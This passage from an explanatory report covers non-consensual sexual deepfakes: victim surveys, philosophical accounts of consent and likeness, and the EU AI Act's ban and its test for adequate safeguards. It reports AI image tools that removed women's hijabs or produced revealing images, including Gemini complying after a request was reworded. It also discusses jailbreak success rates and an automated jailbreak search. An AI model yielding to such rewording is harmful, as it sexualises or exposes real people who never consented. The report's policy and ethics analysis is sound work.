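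The evidence on age is more consistent. The RMIT survey found higher rates among younger adults, people with disabilities, and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. For LGBTQ people, the best figures cover all image-based sexual abuse, including real photographs. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites rates of 38.5% for LGBTQ respondents and 22.6% for all respondents in the 2023 survey. Samples of other groups are too small to support conclusions. The 2023 survey had 93 non-binary respondents, and an average rate of 2.2% would mean about two victims among them.

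### How the public judges making, viewing and sharing

Umbach and colleagues asked all respondents whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The average was above zero for every act in every country. Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and paying someone to make one scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself. The researchers suggest that people may see payment as a sign of malice.

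Respondents were somewhat more lenient about fakes than about real material. Sharing a real intimate image without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake, and filming someone without consent scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. Whether the target was a celebrity made almost no difference (0.03 points). Women judged every deepfake act more harshly than men did, by between 0.37 and 0.58 points. Only 28% of respondents had known even a little about deepfake pornography beforehand.

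A relationship with the target seems to matter more than fame. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It’s still abuse*, gave 7,231 adults short fictional cases that varied the target and what happened to the image. People judged fakes of an intimate partner more harshly than fakes of a celebrity, perhaps because a partner's fake also betrays trust. They found images made only for personal use less unacceptable than images made for distribution. (Whether making an image can be wrong even if nobody ever learns of it is a question for the next section.)

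According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, participants in Brigham and colleagues' (2024) study strongly opposed both creating and sharing such imagery, especially when it showed sexual acts. Their judgments varied with their gender, their views on sexual consent and the relationship to the creator. A poll that asks about "sexual deepfakes" in general will therefore average over cases that people judge quite differently.

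The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales. About 25% either agreed that it was acceptable to view, share, create or sell sexual deepfakes made without consent, or felt neutral about it. The share who approve is smaller, because the figure includes neutral answers, which some people may have chosen because they had never thought about the subject. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that "almost one in six" had made a deepfake or would do so, but that figure includes humorous and political deepfakes.

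### What it does to the people shown

Most of the interview evidence concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes real photographs and recordings. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reviews several such studies. The people interviewed described depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. They also described losing control, blaming themselves, no longer trusting others, and staying constantly alert in case it happened again, and many became isolated.

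It isn't certain how much of this applies to synthetic images. A real intimate image often comes from a current or former partner, so the harm can include a betrayal that a stranger's fake does not. But a fake can cause much of the same damage if viewers believe it is real, and one respondent in the 2023 survey asked how anyone could prove that they weren't the person in the image. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called for more research on the psychological impact of deepfakes on women. Researchers at Monash University have since interviewed victims and perpetrators of sexualised deepfake abuse in Australia. The university's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes the study as the first to include both.

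The RMIT survey gives the best numbers specific to AI. Almost 87% of those affected reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, though one bad week would count as much as a lost job. Women reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety, so the higher rate among men doesn't mean that men suffer more of the total harm. Perpetrators, by contrast, often regard what they did as a joke, according to Hedrih.

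Reactions to image-based abuse vary. In an earlier study of 957 people, which Umbach, Henry and Beard cite, 61% described negative feelings about their most significant experience of it, while 39% felt neutral or positive. More than half still reported harm to their health and relationships, and over a third experienced harassment. Studies of men's mental health disagree. One found no difference in wellbeing between male victims and other men, while another found psychological problems over five times as likely among male victims. These comparisons can't establish whether the abuse caused the problems or people who were already struggling were more exposed to it.

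Victims may plausibly withdraw from public life, but this has been poorly measured. *Traces of Abuse* notes that victims can come to distrust strangers and change how they behave online. People who have never found an image of themselves can also be afraid. In a representative survey of 1,403 UK adults cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. The audits of politicians show who is exposed, but nobody tracked whether those politicians spoke less, posted fewer photographs or left office.

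In the 2023 survey, 31% of victims of any image-based abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone, and 39% had reported it, counting reports to platforms. Another 16% didn't answer the question. In other studies, people who kept silent most often gave embarrassment as the reason, and some thought talking wouldn't help.

Reporting an image can itself be distressing. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qiwei and colleagues, who found that platforms' reporting processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective. The person shown usually has to find the image first, and getting it taken down may not remove the traces. More than a month after authorities seized one large deepfake website, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google. Anyone searching for one of those politicians could come across her name beside the title of a pornographic page that no longer existed.

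## Arguments about consent and dignity

Henry, Beard and Given found that people judge a sexual deepfake less harshly if its maker keeps it for personal use. That leaves open whether a private image wrongs anyone. Three cases help test the possible answers. In each, a man uses AI to make a realistic sexual image of a woman without her consent. In the shared case, he posts it as if it were real. In the private case, he keeps it, and no one else ever learns of it. In the labelled case, he posts it with a clear notice that it is fake.

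Sharing sexual deepfakes is easy to condemn because victims report serious harm. The philosopher Kirkpatrick observes that most accounts of what is wrong with deepfakes concern harm to the victim's mind or reputation, to people's trust in what they see and hear, or to society. Keeping the images private removes most of the harm to the woman, and labeling them as fake removes most of the deception, so if making them is still wrong, it must be for some other reason.

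### The pervert's dilemma

Carl Öhman, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued that the usual reaction to sexual deepfakes is surprisingly hard to defend. Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), a philosophy blog, describes that reaction as the view that nothing could justify faking sexual imagery of someone who has neither agreed to such imagery nor taken part in any. Speaking to Malbas (2019), in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, Öhman described a deepfake as a realistic video in which an algorithm has placed one person's face on another's body.

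In Öhman's example, B takes a video that A has posted publicly and uses it to make a pornographic deepfake, knowing that A would disapprove. Öhman stipulates that A can never find out and that nobody can distribute the result. Three claims then conflict:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent is normally permissible.
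3. In this example, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Anyone who accepts the first two claims has to find a moral difference between making a deepfake and fantasizing. Öhman considers whether a deepfake might take more effort and so suggest worse intent, but an elaborate fantasy also takes effort, and making a deepfake now takes almost none. A file can spread, unlike a thought, but the example rules that out, and Öhman believes most people would still object, though he admits he has no data on this. Respondents in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues leaned towards criminalizing every deepfake act they were asked about, but they may well have been picturing images that could leak.

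Öhman's solution is that two things can be alike or different depending on which features matter for the question. A hospital that has become a school is the same building to someone who needs directions, but not to someone who needs a doctor. He argues that the deepfake is no worse than a fantasy if we look only at A and B, but that deepfake pornography as a social practice involves men making pornography of women on a large scale, which helps to degrade women as a group. Sexual fantasy as such, he argues, has no comparable role. The practice doesn't depend on any single deepfake, in his view, just as a heap of sand remains a heap whichever grain someone removes.

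Öhman's account explains why a fake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush, a comparison he makes himself. It is less able to explain the wrong done to the woman in the private case. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that arguments about women as a group don't explain how a deepfake wrongs the person it depicts. On Öhman's account, her complaint is much the same as any other woman's, although the picture is of her. The man can also reply that the practice would be just as harmful without his one image. And Öhman accepts that the wrong depends on what is common in a society. A man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen, then destroys them, may do nothing wrong because few people do this, and the same reasoning would seem to excuse whoever made the first deepfake.

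Another reply is that the example has little bearing on real images. Writing about deepfake pornography in 2023, Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins note that someone could in theory make a deepfake on an isolated computer in a bunker, but that this must be exceedingly rare. A commercial image generator offers no such secrecy, because the provider may keep a record and have staff review it. Even a 1% chance of a leak each year adds up to 18% over 20 years. The risk of a leak makes creating the image reckless, as drunk driving is reckless even when nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't show that creating a perfectly secure image would be wrong.

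The claim about fantasy is also open to question, since some philosophers hold that a fantasy can be wrong if it cultivates a wrongful desire, such as a desire to rape. Story and Jenkins add that fantasies and private deepfakes can both change how someone treats the person they are about, which is often a reason against either. Deepfakes might then differ from fantasies only in degree, in that someone can return to a vivid picture every day.

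### Control over one's likeness

A right to control one's own likeness would give the woman depicted a complaint that is specifically hers. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) proposes such a right, which it calls a right to digital self-representation. Under it, nobody may use data representing a person's face or voice to make highly realistic footage that shows the person in ways they would object to.

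De Ruiter's argument begins with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, because they have wills and aims of their own. This principle alone doesn't explain why faking someone's face should be worse than ignoring her wishes about something else, so De Ruiter adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are bodies rather than having them. Writers on the ethics of face transplants similarly call the face central to identity. Other people know us largely through our faces and voices, so someone who fakes them interferes with how we become who we are to others.

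De Ruiter's account works well for deepfakes labelled as fake. One woman de Ruiter quotes found it "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be", and she could feel this even if nobody believed the video. De Ruiter treats deception and the maker's intent as separate considerations, so a label removes the objection about deception but not the woman's.

Deepfakes kept private are a harder case. De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake wrongs its target even if nobody else sees it, but in Öhman's example the target doesn't see it either. Nothing then disturbs her identity in the eyes of others, so only the Kantian argument is left. A fantasy arguably also uses her for someone else's pleasure, so anyone who makes that argument must either condemn fantasies too or explain why a realistic file is different if nobody else will open it. The right also covers only realistic footage,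 so it excludes an explicit cartoon or story about a real neighbour, although a chatbot might write the story and she might mind it just as much.

Story and Jenkins argue that people have an interest in deciding how they relate to others, and therefore a right that nobody tamper with their social identity. Deliberately distributing a non-veridical representation of someone (one that doesn't match reality) without their consent violates this right if the misrepresentation is socially significant. A clip that puts Jim Carrey's face into a dull scene from *Spider-Man* doesn't meet that condition. They call the violation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against the act, though other reasons can outweigh it.

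Story and Jenkins's explanation of why deepfakes are especially troubling is relevant to labelled ones. A lifelike video is harder to doubt than a written rumour because it has more of what they call phenomenal immediacy. They also draw on the idea that an experience can keep affecting how we treat someone after we have forgotten it. A colleague who watches a labelled fake may know that it isn't real and still find it hard to look at the woman in the same way. How often this happens is an empirical question. If a label prevented it completely, it is hard to see what tampering would remain.

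In the private case, Story and Jenkins largely give up the first claim of Öhman's dilemma. Tampering implies intent, and someone who makes an image only for himself need not intend to change the woman's social identity. They find private deepfakes worrying but possibly not wrong in themselves. This position is consistent, but it has the uncomfortable implication that a woman who finds a folder of such images on a colleague's computer could complain about the risk he took and how he has treated her since, but perhaps not about his making them.

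### Domination and forced denial

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call what that colleague did virtual domination. Users of early deepfake forums casually requested particular actresses in particular sex acts. The person who makes or orders such an image decides everything the woman appears to do, regardless of her will. Because users asked for specific women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances, Rini and Cohen think power matters to some of them as much as physical gratification does.

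A man can enjoy this kind of control without an audience, and knowing that the image is fake doesn't lessen his enjoyment, so the idea applies both to images kept private and to images labelled as fake. But he can also control everything she does in a fantasy. Rini and Cohen's evidence also comes mostly from communities that traded these videos and encouraged one another. Someone who makes a single affectionate picture of a former partner doesn't fit the description well, although the former partner might object just as strongly.

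Face-swapped videos also affect the pornographic performer whose body appears below another person's face. Rini and Cohen count her among those who never consented. Because the original footage accurately shows what she did, Story and Jenkins instead regard the reuse as a kind of exploitation, in which someone profits from her work without paying her properly.

Rini and Cohen's other main idea, illocutionary harm, applies when someone illegitimately forces a person to say something she doesn't want to say. They illustrate it with an almost certainly untrue legend about the American politician Lyndon Johnson. In the legend, Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs, to make the man deny it rather than to make voters believe it. In their updated version, the rumour is a deepfake. Most viewers realise it is fake but laugh anyway, journalists ask thinly veiled questions,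 and the politician eventually has to hold a press conference to deny it. This is an illocutionary harm even if everyone accepts his denial, because someone has forced him to make it.

Labeling a sexual deepfake protects the woman it depicts less than it seems to. Anyone can crop the label out, and even if viewers know the video is fake, she may still have to discuss it with her employer, her parents or her children. This harm does not arise when the video is kept private, because nobody asks her about it.

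They also worry, more speculatively, that people could lose confidence in their own memories. In one experiment they cite, participants who watched faked video of themselves cheating at a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. A woman who receives a convincing fake nude of herself could similarly start to wonder whether a former partner had secretly photographed her, unless the image was clearly labeled as fake.

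### Kinds of consent

A person can agree to one use of her image and not to another, and with a photograph she might have agreed to at least four different things. An expert comment for the University of Oxford (2026) includes both the absence of consent and the deliberate sexualisation of the person's body in its definition of a non-consensual sexual deepfake.

| Consent to | Example | What it leaves open |
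|---|---|---|
| Being photographed | A friend takes her picture on a beach | Whether the friend may post it |
| Publication | She puts the picture on a public account | Whether strangers may alter it |
| Editing | She lets someone replace the background | Whether they may change her clothes or body |
| Sexual depiction | She asks for a revealing version for her partner | Whether anyone else may see it |

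Consent to one of these does not imply consent to another, as the last row shows. Someone can agree to a sexual picture but refuse its publication, or publish a picture but refuse any sexual use of it.

Benn uses such distinctions to give an account of all three cases. A couple secretly filmed having sex in a rented flat are wronged because they agreed to the sex but not to the recording. Benn argues that making pornography of someone likewise always requires that person's consent, and that a picture can be "of" someone in two ways. She may be identifiable in it, or it may derive from a photograph of her, which links it to her physically even if nobody could recognise her. Benn illustrates this link with the critic Susan Sontag's observation that most of us would rather have a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare than another splendid portrait.

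Editing does not normally break the link between a photograph and the person in it. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, yet we still call the results photographs of the sitter. Benn concedes that the link can become too weak, for instance if one pixel of someone's photograph supplies the skin colour for a picture of somebody else.

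Changing an image's context can also create a need for consent. The philosopher Michael Rea noticed that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* but would be in *Hustler*, because readers of the two magazines would use it differently. Benn concludes that moving a woman's beach picture to a pornographic website requires her consent, even if nobody alters it, and that adding sexual content to the picture does too.

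Benn locates the wrong in making the picture, so it makes no difference whether the man shares it or labels it as fake. Her argument doesn't depend on damage to reputation, which would not explain why a fake is wrong when it shows only sex that nobody around the woman disapproves of. It doesn't depend on privacy either, because a fake reveals nothing true about the woman and only simulates an intrusion.

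That last point also raises a difficulty, because a hidden camera records something the couple really did, while the private deepfake records nothing about the woman that she hadn't already made public. A fantasy about her also derives from having seen her, so a causal link alone can't distinguish the deepfake from the fantasy. Benn can answer that a picture made from her photograph is an object in the world and a thought is not. Öhman denies that being an object matters morally, and much of the disagreement about the private case depends on whether he is right.

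### How could a system know?

An image generator that allowed sexual pictures of real people with their consent would have to get that consent directly from the person depicted. The user's word would not be enough, and neither would a social network's terms of service. Benn notes that people rarely understand such terms well enough, or have enough freedom to refuse them, for accepting them to count as real consent. Benn also rules out consent by proxy for sexual images, even though a relative may be able to approve an operation for an unconscious patient.

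Users have little reason to lie that consent is missing, so a developer can act on such statements while giving little weight to claims that consent was given. When the Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not agreed, that statement was sufficient grounds for the system to refuse.

A provider could check whether users are the people in the photographs they upload by asking them to take a live picture and comparing the two. Suppose that 10,000 users claim to be the person shown and 1,000 of them are lying. If the comparison wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of honest users, it would stop all but ten of the impostors but also prevent 180 honest users from editing their own pictures. It would not reveal whether a violent partner was coercing the woman in the picture, or let her recall the file if she later changed her mind.

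The check would also create a target for hackers, because the provider would hold pictures of people's faces, possibly their identity documents, and a record of which of them wanted sexual pictures of themselves. A leak could do the most harm to some of the people with the best reasons to explore their sexuality privately, such as a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality. He couldn't change his face as he could a leaked password. The provider could reduce the danger by comparing the pictures on the user's own device and deleting them immediately, or by having a separate company confirm the match without learning its purpose, but users would still have to trust that these safeguards were followed.

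A blanket refusal to sexualise real people needs no identity check and collects no new data, but it turns away honest users as well as impostors.

### Skin or the person's own boundaries

Even a blanket refusal needs a definition of what it forbids. In the Guardian's test of October 2026, described earlier, ChatGPT and Grok would remove a hijab without a jailbreak, but would not remove a dress. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, replied that it would not remove someone's hijab even if it could. Gemini declined at first but complied when asked to make the woman look more "western", so the rewording was in effect a jailbreak.

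The Guardian also tested requests to remove other religious dress. SmarterArticles reports that ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, while Gemini removed the habit at once and the turban after the request was reworded. *Du hijab au turban* (La Presse de Tunisie, 2026) took the results as further proof that AI wavers between flaws and an absence of limits on religious subjects. The tools did have some limits, but they refused most consistently when an edit would have exposed the body.

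The test used AI-generated portraits, but it was prompted by an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament from the National Rally party, had shared the photograph. It isn't clear who made the edit or with what software. WIRED, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes an X user with over 180,000 followers who told Grok to remove three women's hijabs and put them in revealing outfits, and Grok replied with an image. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes image tools that removed hijabs when nobody had asked and gave users no way to keep them.

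A rule about exposed skin is practical because a classifier can check it, it applies equally to everyone, and it requires no information about the person. But it builds in one idea of modesty. For many women who wear a hijab, showing their hair is immodest in a way that wearing a swimsuit would not be for someone else.

The philosophers' accounts apply differently to this case. The turban example shows that the objection may have nothing to do with sex, so an argument about pornography doesn't apply directly, though Benn thinks similar reasoning covers some other uses of a person's image, such as advertising. De Ruiter's right covers the case because it depends only on whether the person would object to the realistic picture. Story and Jenkins's principle also covers it if someone distributes the picture, since whether a woman appears in public without her hijab is socially significant.

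What a person is wearing in a photograph gives some evidence of her boundaries when she can't be asked about them. A developer could forbid edits that uncover any part of a real person that her clothing covers in the original. This rule would protect hair under a hijab and legs under a dress without requiring the system to understand religion. It would also block harmless edits, such as taking off a cyclist's helmet, unless the developer made exceptions. It would miss edits that sexualise someone without uncovering anything, for instance by changing her pose. Clothing also isn't always a free choice, and the rule would block an edit that a woman may want of her own picture, such as removing a headscarf her family makes her wear.

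### Satire, art and other people's morals

A right to veto any realistic picture one dislikes would greatly benefit politicians. De Ruiter's *Why we should rethink our moral intuitions about deepfakes* opens with a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the words, and the video reveals the trick to warn viewers about deepfakes. De Ruiter argues that unsettling our ideas of authenticity does not make a deepfake unethical.

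Under Story and Jenkins's idea of a *pro tanto* wrong, a cartoonist can have a good enough reason for doing something that normally needs permission. Mocking a leader's conduct in office may be such a reason, but it will seldom require a realistic sex scene. A satirist who wants to show a politician naked can draw a caricature that nobody will mistake for a photograph. Öhman would also consider who the target is, since he sees no social problem in people mocking rich and powerful men. But Shultz's audits found that sexual ridicule of politicians falls mostly on women, who still have to make the denials that Rini and Cohen describe even when the ridicule is called satire.

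Similar questions are harder to answer for art, because novels and films have long invented love affairs for real people. De Ruiter distinguishes films from deepfakes because an actor knowingly performs the scene, whereas a deepfake uses the data of the person portrayed. On this view, a filmmaker may stage a historical affair with actors but may not generate it from photographs of someone who would object.

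Consensual uses deserve more attention than they usually get. De Ruiter points out that the technology lets people see themselves in situations they could never be in, or explore in fiction what they would not want to do in life. An adult performer might license her likeness, and a couple might make pictures of each other, so Rini and Cohen go too far when they write that no one consents to deepfake pornography. Refusing such requests doesn't protect the people pictured from anything they object to, but it may still be the right policy if the provider can't tell these users from people who lie about consent.

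In an article for The Conversation, a criminologist who studies sexuality argues that censoring and criminalising deepfake pornography should be open to debate, and warns that new criminal laws can restrict sexual fantasy. When fake pornography of Taylor Swift spread on X, her fans responded without using the law. They reported posts and flooded the site with real pictures of her, but few victims have fans who can do that for them. The warning about fantasy is also much stronger against a law that punishes possession of a private image than against a company that declines to make one, because a refusal leaves people free to imagine what they like.

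The complaint that filters impose one sexual morality is stronger when the people in the picture are invented. Benn lists three common objections to pornography: that it corrupts viewers, encourages violence, and harms women as a group. These objections apply equally to pictures of real and invented people, and none gives a particular person grounds to object to a particular picture. They are also disputed. Rini and Cohen describe a long debate in which some feminists hold that pornography teaches men to see women as objects, while others defend respectful pornography as an expression of women's sexuality. They add that deepfakes are objectionable whichever side is right.

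A developer can forbid sexual images of real people on grounds of consent without taking any position on erotica. Forbidding an explicit story about two fictional adults needs a different justification, such as the company's reputation, the age of its users or a belief that erotica is harmful. If the company justifies that ban by appealing to consent, critics can fairly reply that the story involves no real person whose consent is needed.

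Image generators blur the boundary in one respect, because they learn to draw invented bodies from photographs of real people. Benn notes that if the link between a person and her photograph never breaks, everyone in the training data might have a claim against every pornographic image the model produces. The one-pixel example suggests that the link usually breaks, but Benn leaves open where. An invented woman may also resemble a real one by chance. By Benn's reasoning, the picture is not of the real woman if nothing causally links it to her. By Story and Jenkins's reasoning, nobody has deliberately misrepresented her. Her colleagues may still believe the picture shows her, and she will then have to correct them.

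## What regulators have found, and the legal test for adequate safeguards

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers dedicated nudification services and general-purpose generators with inadequate safeguards. Regulators and courts will therefore have to decide how well a product must resist jailbreaks, which developers had mostly decided for themselves.

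### What the EU ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices that the EU prohibits. The Commission's annual review of that list found a potential gap in its coverage of systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, which it did not include, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a notice on a Portuguese government website. In June 2026, Parliament approved an amendment to ban such systems by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The same vote postponed other parts of the Act, so the abstentions may have had little to do with the ban.

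The amendment, contained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits offering or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover that particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a beach photograph, or lets a friend replace its background, has not given this consent. The regulation also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and whether or not the child is identifiable.

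The recitals make the ban on intimate images narrower than it first appears. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes from the ban images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and realistic images of partly naked people that reveal none of those parts and show no sexual activity.

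Much of what people asked Grok for in January 2026 would therefore fall outside the ban if the person shown was an adult. A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini she never wore doesn't reveal her intimate parts as the recital defines them. xAI's announced block on editing real people into revealing clothing covers more than the EU ban. Editing out a woman's hijab is also outside the ban, although national laws on privacy and image rights may give her a claim.

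Editing an existing intimate picture counts as manipulation only if the edit exposes more of the person or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Using AI to brighten or caption a stolen nude photograph does not breach this ban, though sharing the result may well break other laws.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A marketing agency that jailbreaks a lawful generator to undress a real person would meet that condition, but one that got such a picture by accident would not. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law therefore governs a man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague at home, and the AI Act can affect only whether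 a company may offer him the tool.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could face one of up to €280,000.

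### The test for systems built for another purpose

A provider can work out whether the ban applies to its system by answering three questions.

1. Is making the prohibited material the system's intended purpose?
2. If not, is such material still a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification?
3. If it is, does the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about?

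A system is illegal if it is intended to make the prohibited material, but one built for another purpose is illegal only if such material is a foreseeable, reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) adds that in a general-purpose product the ban applies to the part that generates the prohibited content. A company could therefore presumably keep its chatbot online while it withdraws or repairs the image editor.

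A service intended to make intimate pictures with consent can be lawful, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box that users tick to confirm they have permission could hardly meet that standard.

Whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. An image editor that can change people's clothes in photographs carries a risk that a floor plan generator does not. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. The regulation sets no minimum success rate, so it is unclear whether a prompt that works once in 500 attempts produces a reproducible outcome.

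A jailbreak written in ordinary words involves no technical modification, so most jailbreaks of commercial products fall within the test. Retraining a model on explicit pictures is probably a significant modification. Deleting an open-weight model's only filter is harder to classify. It is significant if the word refers to the effect on the system, but may not be if the word refers to the effort required, since deletion may take only a moment. In that case, the original developer would have to expect it.

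The European Union's examples of safeguards match the layers of a typical commercial system: cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt filters, output classifiers, usage restrictions, and ways to detect and report abuse. No provider has to use all of them. Recital 12 treats preventive measures as adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment must cover known misuse and foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

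Adequate measures must meet both conditions, so a provider can't defend a weak filter merely by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak. The standard will also rise as defences improve, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. Because the test includes the word "demonstrably", a provider that has never measured its failure rate will struggle to show that it has reduced that rate.

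### An invented generator

Suppose a company runs a photo editor on its website and advertises it for holiday pictures and online shops. It tests the editor on photographs of adult volunteers. None of 3,000 plain requests to undress them succeeds, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.1%. An outside researcher then reports a jailbreak that works in 6% of attempts. The company's fix reduces this to 0.5%, and people try the jailbreak 2,000 times a day.

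| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success per attempt | 6% | 0.5% |
| At least one success in ten independent attempts | 46% | 5% |
| Prohibited images per day | 120 | 10 |

The editor alters pictures of people and the company knows of a jailbreak, so intimate images are a foreseeable outcome, though not the editor's intended purpose. They are also reproducible, because the jailbreak requires only words and anyone who repeats it ten times has nearly an even chance of success. The company's position therefore depends on its safeguards.

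The test with plain requests helps the company, but its safeguards also have to withstand foreseeable circumvention. If the same jailbreak succeeded only 0.5% of the time on comparable editors, the company would find its 6% rate hard to defend. A regulator would have to run the same test on each product to make that comparison.

Users make about 480 prohibited images before the repair if the company fixes the weakness within four days of the report, and 10,800 if it takes 90 days. The regulation sets no deadline for repairs, but a provider that runs the system on its own servers and leaves a reported jailbreak open for three months would struggle to show that it corrects misuse.

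A record of quick repairs can also be misleading. Suppose the company fixed five jailbreaks in a year, each within a week, but three worked again after someone reworded the prompt. That suggests the company blocked particular phrases without fixing the underlying weakness. A regulator would learn more by testing reworded prompts than by counting closed reports.

The company would probably comply on these facts if it repaired the weakness within days, its remaining failure rate was among the lowest for such products, and rewording the prompt didn't bring the old rate back. It would probably not comply if it had known about the 6% rate for months. Reasonable regulators could disagree about the many real cases that will fall between these two.

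The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, and people can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The final version could clarify how often a jailbreak has to work before its result counts as reproducible, or how soon a provider has to make repairs after a report. Commission guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the regulation. The regulation is already clear that a successful jailbreak does not by itself put a provider in breach, and that a provider can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing out that users had to get around them.

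### Who should answer for a jailbreak

Before the EU settled the wording, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, argued that providers with adequate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, reason that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail, so liability for every conceivable use would punish careful providers along with careless ones. They are particularly concerned about open-source developers, who cannot supervise what others do with their models. They want anyone who removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application on it to be liable instead of the original developer.

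They would still have providers build safeguards into both the model and its handling of prompts, review those safeguards continuously, and give users a way to report weaknesses. They also want editing tools to obtain the consent of any real person depicted, with exceptions for art and satire. That rule would cover far more than intimate pictures. Unless it had further exceptions, a tourist would need permission from strangers in the background before brightening a holiday photograph.

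The final regulation follows much of Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann's approach, but they would exempt systems that users can bypass only "with considerable effort", while the regulation considers whether circumvention is foreseeable and whether it needs significant technical modification. White Circle's automated search for jailbreaks took considerable effort but did not modify the commercial generators it attacked. That effort would count in the providers' favour under AlgorithmWatch's proposal, but the regulation may require providers to guard against such attacks once they become foreseeable, and published research makes them easier to foresee.

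The argument for stricter liability is that the people depicted didn't choose the product, can't inspect its safeguards and gain nothing from it, while the provider earns money from it, can measure how often it fails and can pay to make failures rarer. In the invented example, even the repaired editor produces ten prohibited images a day, or 3,650 a year. If the provider has met its legal duty, those depicted may have a claim only against users they can't identify. Making the provider pay for every such image would compensate them and give the provider a reason to improve its safeguards beyond what the law requires.

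Such liability would also have drawbacks. A provider that pays for every missed image but nothing for a false refusal will make its filters stricter, and many of the wrongly refused requests would come from artists, medical users and adults editing their own pictures. Small companies might be unable to get insurance. Developers of open-weight models could face claims over copies they can't recall, so some would stop publishing models. That would reduce misuse only to the extent that people didn't switch to models already available.

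Shultz and colleagues propose "failure to prevent" liability on the British model, as part of a plan that would also place duties on app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. Under British bribery law, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar rule for image generators would still excuse a provider with adequate safeguards, but the provider would have to prove that they were adequate. This would make sense because the provider has the logs, test results and repair records, while the person depicted usually has only the picture.

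The EU ban leaves remedies under national law in place, so a court could order a provider to compensate a victim even if a regulator considered the provider's safeguards adequate. A legislator could therefore fine only careless providers and still make all providers contribute to a compensation fund.

Open-weight models remain the hardest case. Köver reports that under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is liable for the modified system as a new product. This rule is fair to the original developer, but it helps the person depicted only if the authorities can find whoever made the change. The original developer must still take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model. It could publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove harmful adaptations, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

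### Removal, criminal law and free speech

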